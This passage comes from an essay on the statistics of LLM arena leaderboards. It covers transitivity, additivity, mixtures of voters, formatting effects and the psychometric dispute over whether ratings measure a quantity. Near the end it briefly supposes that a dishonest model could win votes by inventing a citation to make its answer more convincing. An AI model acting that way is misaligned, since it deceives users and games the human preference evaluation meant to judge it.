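Suppose all voters care about accuracy and style, and count a point of style as half a point of accuracy. Model A has 1.0 points for accuracy and 0.4 for style, B has 0.2 and 1.2, and C has none of either. The weighted totals are 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, the same strengths as in the running example. If the log-odds of each contest equal the difference between two totals, the win probabilities are exactly additive. Nobody could tell from the votes, however many there were, that A is more accurate and B has better style.

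However, the totals depend on how much weight voters give each trait. If voters began to count style as much as accuracy, A and B would both score 1.4, and A's share of votes against B would fall from 60% to 50% even though neither model had changed. The votes cast before the weights changed would pass every test, and so would the votes cast afterward.

A bias can go undetected in the same way. Xing points out that voters may have a constant preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Each model's quality and its advantage from this preference then add up to a single strength, and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. The ratings can still rank the worse of two models higher if the preference is strong enough.

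With the same two traits, voters who overlook small differences could still produce a cycle, as Tversky's participants did.

### Voters who disagree

Condorcet's paradox can also occur when people sometimes vote against their own ranking. Suppose three equal groups rank the models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and everyone votes according to their group's ranking 90% of the time. Two groups favour A over B and one favours B, so A wins (90% + 90% + 10%)/3, or 63%, of the votes against B. By symmetry, B wins 63% against C, and C wins 63% against A. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 1.64.

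The cycle is this large because the groups have strong preferences. Suppose instead that each group follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with a positive strength for its first choice, zero for its second and a negative strength of the same size for its third. The last column gives the votes per pair needed for an 80% chance of rejecting additivity at the 5% level.

| Strengths within each group | First choice beats third, within a group | Each model beats the next, all votes | Votes needed per pair |
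|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −2 | 98% | 59.3% | About 80 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 88% | 52.7% | About 900 |
| 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 73% | 50.5% | About 31,000 |

In the last row, the groups still rank the models in three contradictory orders, but the pooled contests are almost even. The link function is nearly linear around 50%, so pooling votes is nearly the same as averaging the groups' strengths, which gives each model a single strength. Closely matched models can therefore pass the tests even if voters disagree about all of them.

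### Different voters, identical results

In some cases, no test on pairwise votes could detect the disagreement, because a different population would give exactly the same results. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes two such populations. In the first, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins 60% of the votes in each of the 15 pairs.

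These results satisfy weak and moderate transitivity, and the plain version of strong transitivity. They violate additivity, which would require a to win 69% of its votes against c. The violation is the same size in both populations, so we can't use it to tell which one we have.

The difference matters to someone who tries only the top three models. In the first population, 40% of users prefer each of the other three models to any of the top three, while in the second, every user's favourite is among the top three.

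Haghtalab and colleagues propose judging a leaderboard by local stability. A shortlist of k models is locally stable if, for every model left out, at most 1/k of users prefer it to everything on the list. In the first population, the shortlist of a, b and c is not locally stable, because 40% of users prefer f to all three. Ranking f second would make shortlists of every length locally stable. But f loses 60% of its votes against every other model, so its rank would no longer reflect a strength that voters agree on.

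In experiments based on LMArena votes, Haghtalab and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry ranking can violate local stability and that their own method does substantially better. The experiments are partly simulated because Arena doesn't collect whole rankings from its visitors. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. For a single shortlist of k models, it limits the dissatisfied share to about 16/k, which is below 100% only when the list has more than 16 models. A platform applying the method to real users would have to ask each of them for a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the shortlist's length.

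### One trait that fails the tests

Suppose all voters agree on what makes an answer better. A has one unit more of this trait than B, and B one unit more than C. Voters differ only in their slope, which is how steeply their log-odds of preferring the better model rise with the gap. Half have a slope of 0.5 and half a slope of 3.

For a gap of one unit, the first half choose the better model 62% of the time and the second half 95%, which pools to 79%, or a log-odds of 1.31. For the two-unit gap between A and C, the shares are 73% and 99.8%, which pool to 86%, or a log-odds of 1.85. Additivity would require twice the one-unit value, a log-odds of 2.62 or 93%, so it fails even though a single trait orders all the models.

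A different link function would fix this failure, because the pooled win probability still depends only on the gap. If different voters judge different pairs, the probability also depends on which voters judge each pair. If only voters with the lower slope compared A with C, A would win 73% of those votes, less than the 79% in each of the other two contests, and even moderate transitivity would fail. A majority cycle would still be impossible as long as every voter favours the model with more of the trait.

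A cycle is also possible if voters disagree about whether the trait is good. Suppose the three models differ only in answer length, with A the longest, C the shortest, and one unit between neighbours. 40% of voters prefer longer answers, with a slope of 3, and 60% prefer shorter ones, with a slope of 1. The first group's preference is strong enough to decide the contests between neighbours, so A beats B and B beats C, each with 54% of the votes. Between A and C, the length gap is twice as large. This barely raises the first group's already high support for A, but it raises the second group's support for C by more, so C beats A with 53%.

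A confirmed majority cycle therefore rules out a single trait that all voters want more of, but the models could still differ in only one respect.

### Evidence from tasks with one dimension

The slopes in the worked example are plausible. Xing reanalysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target orientation. The experimenters set the angles, so the correct answer depended on one physical dimension and the size of the gap was known.

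The participants' slopes nevertheless ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one step, the person with the lowest slope would choose correctly 61% of the time and the person with the highest slope 94%. Pooling these two people equally would give a log-odds of 1.23 for one step and 1.76 for two, but additivity requires the two-step value to be twice the one-step value, or 2.46. Xing describes the pooled choices of all 25 people as following a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14, so the whole group presumably departed less from additivity.

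Language models violate transitivity on one-dimensional questions too. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models make pairwise choices in four tasks. One task was to say which of two US cities has the larger population. They varied the wording and presented each pair in both orders. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of strong transitivity were larger than a single scale with independent noise could explain. Violations remained when they held wording and order fixed.

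The errors were concentrated on particular cities. In the choices of DeepSeek-R1 14B, 13.8% of the sets of three cities that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all sets. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of several consistent rankings to these choices. Denver, the 19th largest city, came third in two of the rankings and 41st in the most heavily weighted one.

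Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence that the choices combine several orderings. Their mixture of orderings predicted held-out choices better in some tasks, but the gain was small or absent for city populations. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from correlated noise. Whatever their cause, the violations show that a judge with one factual criterion can still fail strong transitivity.

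### Why might votes between near-copies be more decisive?

The clearest violation in Arena votes is that voters separate related models more sharply than the ratings imply. Correlated noise, limited attention, and a mixture of voters or prompts could each explain this.

**Correlated noise.** If the fluctuations in Thurstone's model are normal, have the same standard deviation σ for every model and have a correlation of ρ between A and B, then

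P(A,B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If unrelated models have a correlation of ρ₀, the decisiveness of a related pair is

k = √((1 − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ))

Bakshi and colleagues use this formula to convert their multipliers into correlations. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, the correlations are 0.47 for versions of one model, 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for other models from the same lab. If unrelated models already have a correlation of 0.3, they rise to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44. All six values are approximate because the multipliers come from a logistic model.

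The PRISM ratings, from 1,396 people, allow a rough check. The residual ratings of two answers on the same screen had a correlation of 0.50 for versions, 0.27 for sizes, 0.33 for the same lab and 0.14 for unrelated models. With these correlations, the formula gives multipliers of 1.31 for versions, 1.09 for sizes and 1.13 for the same lab, compared with 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 in the 2024 Arena votes. The figures are close for versions and the same lab, but not for sizes. This is only mild support, because the ratings of related models could also move together if some people like a whole model family more than others do.

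**Limited attention.** Xing writes the log-odds of a vote as

η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in quality that the voter would find after careful thought, β measures how much attention reaches that difference, and η is a tendency to favour one answer for other reasons. The equation draws on economic theories in which people stop examining their options when further information isn't worth the effort. A vote near 50% can then mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better but the difference is hard to notice.

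If near-copies are harder to tell apart, β should be smaller for them and their contests should be closer to even than the ratings imply. Correlated noise would have the opposite effect, and Bakshi and colleagues point out that the votes are consistent with correlated noise.

This counts against the simplest attention account, but Xing's equation doesn't specify which pairs get more attention. When two answers match in most respects, the remaining difference may be easier to see. Voters also declare more ties between near-copies, as one would expect if some of them miss the difference.

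Answer length doesn't settle the question either. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of difference in length made votes about 8% less decisive. This may be because answers of very different lengths share less noise, because they take more effort to compare, or both.

Pooling votes from different kinds of voters or prompts can produce the same pattern even if every vote follows Bradley–Terry. Suppose A and B are near-copies and C is an unrelated model. A is 0.5 stronger than B, and B is as strong as C on average. The tone that A and B share adds 1 to the strength of both for the half of voters who like it and subtracts 1 for the half who dislike it.

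The shared tone cancels out between A and B, so A wins 62.2% of those votes. B and C split their votes evenly. A beats C in 82% of votes from people who like the tone and 38% of votes from the rest, or 59.8% overall. In log-odds, A leads B by 0.50 and C by 0.40. Votes between the near-copies, A and B, are therefore 1.26 times as decisive as votes between A and C, the same multiplier as for size pairs.

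The explanations overlap because "noise" in Thurstone's model can include stable differences between people or prompts as well as fluctuation in one person's judgement. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena votes can't be used to distinguish similarity within a single vote from a mixture of voters. In the table, noise therefore means only fluctuation within one person, and each voter in a mixture is assumed to follow Bradley–Terry on each prompt.

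| Explanation | Votes between near-copies | Can it produce a majority cycle? | One person, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise | More decisive | No | Effect remains |
| Limited attention | Less decisive, if near-copies are harder to tell apart | Only if voters also favour one side for other reasons | Effect remains |
| Mixed voters or prompts | More decisive, if opinions differ about what the copies share | Yes | Effect disappears |

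### How much do topics and formatting matter?

In the shared-tone example, the two halves of voters differ by 2 units of log-odds. For mixing to explain the multipliers, real voters or prompts must differ by about that much in how strongly they favour whole families of models.

Some of this variation is between topics. In the 2025 release, Bakshi and colleagues compared each model's win rate in 20 topics with the rate its overall rating predicted. Related models tended to exceed or fall short of their predicted rates in the same topics. Compared with unrelated models, the correlation was 0.34 higher for versions of the same model, 0.12 higher for different sizes of the same model, and 0.15 higher for models from the same lab.

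But giving every model a separate strength in each topic didn't remove the extra decisiveness. The multipliers rose in the 2025 release, as described earlier, and in a release of about 106,000 votes from summer 2024, where they went from 1.57 to 1.65 for versions, 1.30 to 1.40 for sizes and 1.19 to 1.23 for the same lab. With 50 topics they were larger still. Differences between broad topics are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but prompts within a topic can still vary a lot.

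Dividing prompts more finely leaves fewer votes per group. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) sorts Arena prompts into 30 contexts and fits separate model strengths in each to use in simulations. The five models it selects needed as few as five comparisons in a context. That may be enough to build a plausible simulation, but not to measure how much preferences really differ between contexts.

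Voters may value formatting differently from task to task. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) added differences in formatting, length and language to the Bradley–Terry equation, using 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. In the model with all these features, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds.

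Effects that are the same in every contest wouldn't cause violations, but several of these effects did vary:

- In a model of formatting alone, bold text went with 30% higher odds when people voted after one prompt, but only 7% higher after a longer conversation.
- Code blocks went with 13% higher odds on coding tasks and 6% lower odds on writing tasks.
- The estimate for bold text ranged from 15% higher odds on education to 64% on politics.

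The last range is the widest of the three, but it is only 0.35 units of log-odds. If two equal halves of voters differed by that much about a trait that two near-copies share, the multiplier would be about 1.01, so variation of this size can't by itself explain multipliers of 1.26 or 1.37. Formatting could matter more where answers differ by several standard deviations, or in combination with many other traits.

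Formatting has a larger effect on the ratings themselves. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. It is unclear whether this removes a bias or part of an answer's quality, since good answers may also be better organised. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjustments didn't bring the ranking closer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of capability that combines results from many benchmarks. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all the features.

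### Rankings by language

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about mixed voters. It argues that the overall Arena ranking hides coherent groups with conflicting preferences, divided mainly by language. Moondra and colleagues used about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models, and fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings to groups of votes defined by language, language family and task. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the rankings for language families. Grok-4, one of the five, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages.

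Models probably do differ in how well they handle particular languages, but several of the figures don't measure disagreement between groups. Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair. That would also happen if every voter had the same 64% chance of choosing the favourite in each pair, because the 36% of votes for the loser would cancel an equal number for the winner. They also convert a 50-point gap on Arena's leaderboard into a win probability of 53%, but on the Elo scale it is 57%.

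The rankings for small groups are likely to look more accurate than they are. A group could have as few as 50 votes, and Moondra and colleagues judged each ranking by how well it fitted the votes used to produce it. With 51 free strengths, a ranking can fit 50 votes almost perfectly even if people vote at random. They did compare the spread of ratings with the spread across random groups of votes, but this controls for noise only if the random groups were equally small.

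They also found five rankings that together cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote is covered if at least one of the rankings gives the winner a high enough chance. High coverage is easy to achieve without any real groups of voters, since a ranking with wide gaps and its exact reverse would together cover every vote.

A fairer test would fit the rankings to some of the votes in each language and use them to predict the rest. If separate model strengths for each language predicted the remaining votes better than a single set did, that would be good evidence that the strengths differ by language. This wouldn't show that the voters want different things, because the models' answers also change with the language.

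### What data would separate the explanations?

The public Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues used don't identify voters, and voters judge each prompt only once, so noise within one person can't be distinguished from disagreement between people. Repeated votes by identified people on the same pairs of answers would be the most useful addition.

In the example with three rotated rankings, a voter who sees the same pair twice gives the same verdict both times in 82% of cases. Two voters chosen at random agree only 54% of the time. If all voters were alike and chose the winner of each pair 63% of the time, both figures would be 54%. A few hundred repeated votes would be enough to tell these cases apart, provided voters don't repeat their first answer from memory.

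Having other people judge the same pair is less informative. *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents on web-browsing tasks, showed new annotators the pairs its original users had judged. The annotators agreed with one another on 57.6% of questions, and on 83% excluding ties. The paper suggests that people differ more in when they call a tie than in how they rank the agents.

That is plausible, but removing ties would raise agreement even among random voters, because it leaves two choices instead of three. Agreement of 83% would also arise if everyone favoured the same agent and each voted for it 91% of the time, or if 91% of people always preferred that agent and the rest always preferred the other. Only repeated votes by the same person would distinguish these two explanations.

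Separating the effects of voters from those of prompts requires several people to judge the same prompts and each person to judge several. The comparisons should also form triangles, with two near-copies and an unrelated model answering the same prompt. If votes between the near-copies remain more decisive within each person and prompt, a mixture can't be the whole explanation.

To distinguish correlated noise from limited attention, an experimenter has to change how much voters notice. The experimenter could mark, for a random half of the voters, the passages where two answers differ. The markings should make votes between near-copies more decisive and reduce ties if voters usually miss the differences, but change little if voters already notice them.

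Recording how long people take to vote may also help. In the bar experiment, choices took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Xing estimates that response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while a single choice carried almost none. He suggests that timing could distinguish a close contest from one in which voters miss a large difference. The experiment doesn't establish this, because its large gaps were easy to see. If a large difference were hidden in two long answers, people might take as long to vote as they would with a small one, or they might miss it and vote quickly.

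## Can a rating be read as an amount of something?

On the Mohs scale of hardness, diamond is 10 and corundum is 9 because diamond scratches corundum. Gypsum is 2 and talc is 1 for the same reason. The numbers give only the order in which minerals scratch one another, so these two one-point differences need not represent equal differences in hardness. On the Celsius scale, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. Leaderboard ratings look like temperatures, but the votes behind them might support only a ranking of the models.

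### Order, scale and quantity

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, defines a simple order by three conditions on "greater than". The relation is transitive, no two levels are each greater than the other, and of any two different levels, one is greater. Models form a simple order if the votes satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and there are no exact draws.

If differences on a scale are meaningful, we can also compare the sizes of the gaps between scores. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, explain the distinction between ordinal and cardinal scales using the numbers that economists assign to preferences. The numbers are ordinal if any increasing transformation of them would work equally well. They are cardinal if we may change only the zero point and the unit, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Such a change keeps equal differences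 equal.

A quantity in the strict sense is an attribute whose levels add, under conditions that Otto Hölder set out in 1901. Any two levels have a sum, which is larger than either, and the order of adding makes no difference. The larger of two unequal levels equals the smaller plus some third level. There is no smallest level, and the levels form a continuous series. Weight visibly meets these conditions, because two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as the two lumps apart. Perline, Wright and Wainer use this example in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* and point out that temperatures don't combine in this way. AI models don't combine in this way either, but differences can add even where levels don't, as differences in temperature do, so we can ask whether the gaps between models are amounts.

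| What the ratings express | What a 50-point lead tells us |
|---|---|
| An order | The leader ranks higher. A lead of 5 or 500 points would say the same. |
| A scale with meaningful differences | The lead equals any other 50-point gap and is half of a 100-point gap. |
| Amounts of a trait | The leader has a certain amount more of the trait, and the same amount separates any other two models 50 points apart. |

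The psychologist S. S. Stevens offered an easier standard in 1946, when he defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Every leaderboard meets it, and so would one that ranked models by the length of their names. Michell objects that the definition lets people claim to measure an attribute without asking whether it has the structure of a quantity.

### How votes could fix the gaps

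Economists long doubted that choices could reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. Someone who picks coffee over tea shows which drink she prefers but not by how much. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Vilfredo Pareto considered in 1909 whether a consumer can say that one change satisfies her more than another, and dismissed such comparisons as too imprecise for science. In 1935, R. G. D. Allen argued that these comparisons rest on introspection and can't be expressed in acts of choice.

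Repeated choices contain more information because they show how often a person picks one option over another, for example coffee over tea 60% of the time and coffee over water 95% of the time. Gérard Debreu used such frequencies in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, credits him with a simple set of conditions under which choice probabilities rise strictly with the difference in utility, a property called linear stochastic transitivity.

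Debreu's main condition concerns four items, so economists call it the quadruple condition. For any models a, b, c and d,

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d)

If win probabilities depend on differences in strength, the first inequality means that s_a − s_b is at least s_c − s_d. Rearranging gives s_a − s_c ≥ s_b − s_d, which is the second inequality. The earlier example with a fourth model, which no link function could fit, breaks this condition.

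The second condition, solvability, requires enough models to produce every intermediate win rate. If A wins 60% of its votes against one model and 80% against another, there must be a model against which A wins exactly 70%, and likewise for every other value in between.

The two conditions together let us measure one gap with another. In the running example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. By solvability, there is a model M that B beats 60% of the time. Since A beats B equally often, the gap between B and M equals the gap between A and B. If M also beats C 60% of the time, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. This comparison doesn't require choosing a link function. For gaps that aren't whole multiples of each other, we can make the unit smaller by finding a model halfway between A and B, one that loses to A as often as it beats B. If we can keep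 halving, the strengths are fixed except for their zero point and unit.

### A finite leaderboard leaves room

Real leaderboards don't satisfy solvability, because nobody can produce on demand a model that B beats exactly 60% of the time. Suppose the only models are A, B and C, and A beats C 77% of the time. From the three win rates, we can infer that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B, but not how much larger. It could be 1.01 times as large or 100 times, because some increasing curve fits the three win rates in either case.

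More models narrow the range. Suppose M exists but isn't quite in the right place, so that B beats M 58.7% of the time, M beats C 61.1% and A beats M 67.9%. A beats B 59.9% of the time before rounding, so the B–M gap is smaller than the A–B gap and the M–C gap is larger. The A–M gap is the A–B gap plus the B–M gap, so it is less than twice the A–B gap. The M–C gap is smaller than the A–M gap, so it is also less than twice the A–B gap. Adding the B–M and M–C gaps puts the B–C gap between one and three times the A–B gap, and the logistic link makes it exactly twice.

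A long leaderboard contains many such comparisons and could determine the spacing between ratings closely if we knew the exact order of its win probabilities. But learning that order takes many votes, since separating 58.7% from 59.9% by two standard errors would take about 13,000 votes on each pair. In practice, the spacing therefore comes largely from the link function the analyst chose.

### Two links, two spacings

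The choice of link matters most when every model has been compared only with a common baseline, because any link then fits perfectly. The table converts win rates against the baseline into rating leads over it. The logistic column uses the Elo scale. The other two columns use the normal curve and the Cauchy curve, which has much heavier tails. Their units are chosen so that a 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead in every column.

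| Win rate against the baseline | Logistic link | Normal link | Cauchy link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| 60% | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 75% | 191 | 188 | 217 |
| 90% | 382 | 356 | 667 |
| 99% | 798 | 647 | 6,898 |

The links agree for win rates near 50% but differ for high ones. The rating lead needed for a 99% win rate is 11 times the lead needed for 60% with the logistic link, 9 times with the normal and 98 times with the Cauchy.

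The choice of link can even change which of two rating gaps is larger. For three models that win 55%, 90% and 99% of their votes, the gap between the top two is larger than the gap between the bottom two with the logistic link (417 points against 347) but smaller with the normal link (about 290 against 321). Direct contests between the models would show which link is right. Both links predict that the 90% model beats the 55% model 88% of the time, but the logistic link predicts that the 99% model beats the 90% model 92% of the time, while the normal link predicts 85%.

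When models do meet, the logistic and normal links are hard to tell apart because, as Hamilton and colleagues note, they usually produce very similar fits. Very uneven contests give the best evidence for distinguishing them. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the logistic link predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, and the normal link predicts 99.5%. If the first two rates were known exactly, about 1,500 votes between A and C would usually reveal the difference. But if 1.6% of all votes were random clicks, the normal link would also predict 98.8%.

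In *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023) assume only that people are more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it. They don't choose a specific curve, and they drop what they call the convenience assumptions of the logistic and normal models.

Yamasaki learns the link from the votes, and his fitted curve can have flat stretches. If it is flat around 50%, two models with different strengths can have a predicted win rate of exactly 50%. He treats such ties as a benefit when there are too few votes to rank a pair, and recommends ranking models by their total predicted win rates instead of their strengths. But a difference in strength along a flat stretch corresponds to no difference in votes, so it is hard to read as an amount of something.

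Baccelli and Mongin call numbers in this position relatively cardinal. A utility function is relatively cardinal if it is fixed, up to the choice of zero and unit, only for a given format of representation. In their example, a person's ranking of gambles fixes the utilities of the prizes as long as we insist on ranking gambles by average utility. But if all utilities are positive, the square of that average would rank the gambles in the same order.

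Bradley–Terry strengths are relatively cardinal too. Given a logistic link, enough votes determine every ratio of gaps. But we can compute the same win probabilities from ratios of merit instead of differences in strength. A 50-point lead means that A has 1.33 times B's merit, or that A's strength is 0.29 higher. Both mean only that A wins 57% of the votes.

### Games that are transitive but not additive

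If additivity fails, the gaps between ratings become more arbitrary. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) studies games with three players, in which player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. If γ and δ are both above one half, ranking the players by who wins more often in each pair always gives the order 1, 2, 3.

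With equal numbers of games, the ratings rank the players by total wins, which are 2γ for player 1 and 1 − γ + δ for player 2. Player 2 therefore gets the top rating whenever δ is greater than 3γ − 1. In Xing's example, γ is 60% and δ is 88%, so player 2 is rated highest.

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, show that one can always recover the order in a transitive game without ties by rescaling the results first. Write each result as a margin x, the win rate minus the loss rate. In Xing's example, the margins are 0.20 for A over B, 0.20 for A over C and 0.76 for B over C. Replace each margin by

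tanh(βx)/β

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. This function keeps every winner a winner but compresses large margins more than small ones, and a larger β compresses them more. If β is large enough, Elo ratings computed from the new margins put the players in the right order.

With β at 2, the margins become 0.19, 0.19 and 0.45, and A comes first. The gap between B and C is then about eight times the gap between A and B. With β at 5, the order is the same, but the ratio is only about 1.6. Both sets of ratings agree with every majority, so the majorities can't be used to choose between them. Someone who wants to interpret the gaps needs a reason for the rescaling other than getting the order right.

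### The dispute over the Rasch model

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades in tests of ability. In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed that the log-odds of a person answering a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Hamilton and colleagues list his model as one route to Bradley–Terry. If a person gets exactly one of two questions right, the odds that it was the first are e raised to the second question's difficulty minus the first's, because the person's ability cancels out. These odds have the same form as the Bradley–Terry odds that one model beats another in an arena.

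Defenders of the Rasch model connect it with additive conjoint measurement, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. Luce and Tukey wanted to show that differences in an attribute can be meaningful even if nobody can combine two amounts of it. The theory can be applied to a table with a row for each person, a column for each question, and the chance of a correct answer in each cell. If some increasing transformation turns every cell's value into the sum of a row number and a column number, and certain technical conditions hold, then the differences within each set of numbers are meaningful.

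The order of the cells provides a test called double cancellation, which can also be stated for votes. If model a does at least as well against y as b does against x, and b does at least as well against z as c does against y, then a must do at least as well against z as c does against x. If we write each comparison as a difference in strength, adding the first two inequalities cancels b and y and leaves the third.

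Perline and colleagues present the Rasch model as a practical version of this theory that allows for chance. They used data on 490 people released on parole to compare it with a procedure that searches for the best increasing transformation. The "questions" were nine facts about each person, such as whether they had a history of drug use. The two methods' scores had correlations of 0.997 for the people and 0.985 for the facts.

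In *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, written with Fisher, Linacre argues that most physical measurement depends on additivity, meaning that one more unit adds the same amount however much there already is. He concludes that Rasch measures have the practical status of physical measures because their additivity can be demonstrated.

The parole data give a reason for caution. If a fact's difficulty is a fixed amount, we should get the same estimate of it from people with low scores as from people with high ones. Six of the nine facts failed that test at the 1% level. The overall fit was, if anything, too good, but Perline and colleagues acknowledged that the failures undercut it.

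Michell's objection is more basic. He argues that the Rasch model assumes ability is a quantity, so fitting it can't show that ability is one. When the model fits badly, psychometricians usually blame the questions and discard some of them, and with enough effort they can find questions that fit almost any model. (This part of the complaint applies less to Arena, whose vote filters serve other purposes.)

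Michell also points to a paradox. Suppose we could remove every source of error, so that people always answered a question correctly if their ability was high enough and always failed otherwise. The answers would then show only the order of people and questions, and the equal units would disappear, even though more precise observations ought to give more precise measurements. Michell concludes that the units come from assumptions about error.

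Finite gaps between arena ratings depend on voters sometimes preferring the worse model's answer. If they never did, all win rates would be 0% or 100%, and the leaderboard would be a perfect ranking with no finite gaps between models.

I don't think the paradox rules out using errors to measure a quantity. Suppose a kitchen scale has normally distributed random errors with a known standard deviation of one gram. If we weigh two objects many times and the heavier one gives the higher reading 76% of the time, it is one gram heavier. The errors let us infer this real difference in weight, but only because we already knew their shape and size and knew that weight is a quantity. For votes on language models, we don't know the shape or size of the errors, or whether there is a quantity to measure.

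Andrew Kyngdon made a related criticism in 2008, arguing that the Rasch model isn't an instance of representational measurement, which assigns numbers to mirror relations we can observe, such as one rod extending beyond another. The reply, *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), concedes that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically achieve this kind of measurement, but argues that the model could in principle, depending on what one accepts as an observable relation. The theory needs an order among probabilities, but we observe single answers or votes.

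In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, a reply to an earlier paper by Michell, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) defend such models on other grounds. They agree that no test can check by itself the hypothesis that an attribute is a quantity. A test of fit also checks other hypotheses, including that there is only one attribute and that the response curve has the right shape. They say this is normal in science, where no hypothesis is tested in isolation. The models do make predictions, and researchers regularly reject the models.

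They also deny that a real quantity must produce additive results. One question may be harder than another for most people but easier for the most able, perhaps because able people read too much into the second. Both questions would still tell us something about ability. On this view, exact additivity would be a coincidence, and its absence isn't disastrous. The same reasoning applies to arenas, as in the earlier example of voters with different slopes.

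Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that nothing in Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defence refuted his thesis, and he was still defending the paradox in 2014. The two sides disagree more about how much a good fit should persuade us than about the mathematics. I think Michell's caution is right for arena votes. The example of accuracy and style showed that two traits can produce perfectly additive votes, so a good fit would be weak evidence for a single quantity. But Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that a bad fit doesn't rule one out.

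Michell also says that better evidence would have to come from comparisons that the order of the models doesn't already settle. If A is stronger than B and C is weaker than D, A should do better against C than B does against D, whether or not strength is a quantity. The informative comparisons give the stronger model the stronger opponent, as when A meets D and B meets C, because the result then depends on the sizes of the gaps. He would still prefer a theory that explains what would make one task require exactly twice the ability of another, and then predicts the results.

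### An amount of what?

If differences between ratings were meaningful, equal gaps would mean equal odds of winning a vote, for a given population of voters, prompts and rival models. They wouldn't necessarily mean equal differences in ability or honesty.

Imagine voters who care only about factual errors, and three models that make errors in 20%, 10% and 5% of their answers. Suppose each halving of the error rate doubles the odds of winning. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and each halving raises the rating by 120 points. But the first halving prevents errors in ten of every hundred answers, and the second in only five. The rating is an equal-interval scale of the logarithm of the error rate, so anyone who read it as a scale of accuracy would wrongly think the two improvements were the same size.

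Other traits don't correspond to a fixed number of points. Suppose a fault makes a random 10% of a model's answers so bad that they lose every vote. The model's win rate against an equal opponent falls from 50% to 45%, which is equivalent to losing 35 points. Its win rate against a weaker opponent that it used to beat 90% of the time falls to 81%, which is equivalent to losing 130 points. The loss of reliability is the same in both cases, so its effect on the model's leaderboard rating depends on which rivals the model meets.

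Ratings measure honesty even less directly, because a vote records which answer someone preferred. A dishonest model may gain points by inventing a citation if that makes its answer more convincing. The ratings could still be exactly additive if this happened.

The most defensible reading of a rating is the more modest one that a given lead means the same odds of winning anywhere on the leaderboard. A 50-point lead, for example, would always mean winning about 57% of the votes. Michell quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson, who admits that most psychological attributes have no natural unit but similarly values Rasch scales because equal intervals always represent the same difference in the log-odds of solving a question.

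That claim is testable, it makes no assumption about what voters value, and its typical errors on Arena votes are small. It is also less sensitive to the choice of link function than the spacing is, since the logistic and normal links make nearly the same prediction for A against C in the running example.

Michell would say that the usefulness of ratings isn't evidence that they measure a quantity. That is true, but it doesn't matter to someone who uses ratings only to predict votes. It matters when people say that a model has improved "by as much" as its predecessor did, or plot ratings against time to show that progress is speeding up. The shape of such a curve depends on the spacing between ratings, which depends on the link function.

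### Do the gaps stay the same?

A length doesn't depend on which ruler we use. Rasch set a similar requirement, which he called specific objectivity. A comparison of two people shouldn't depend on which questions they answered, and a comparison of two questions shouldn't depend on who answered them. For an arena, this means the rating gap between two models shouldn't depend on their opponents, the voters or the prompts.

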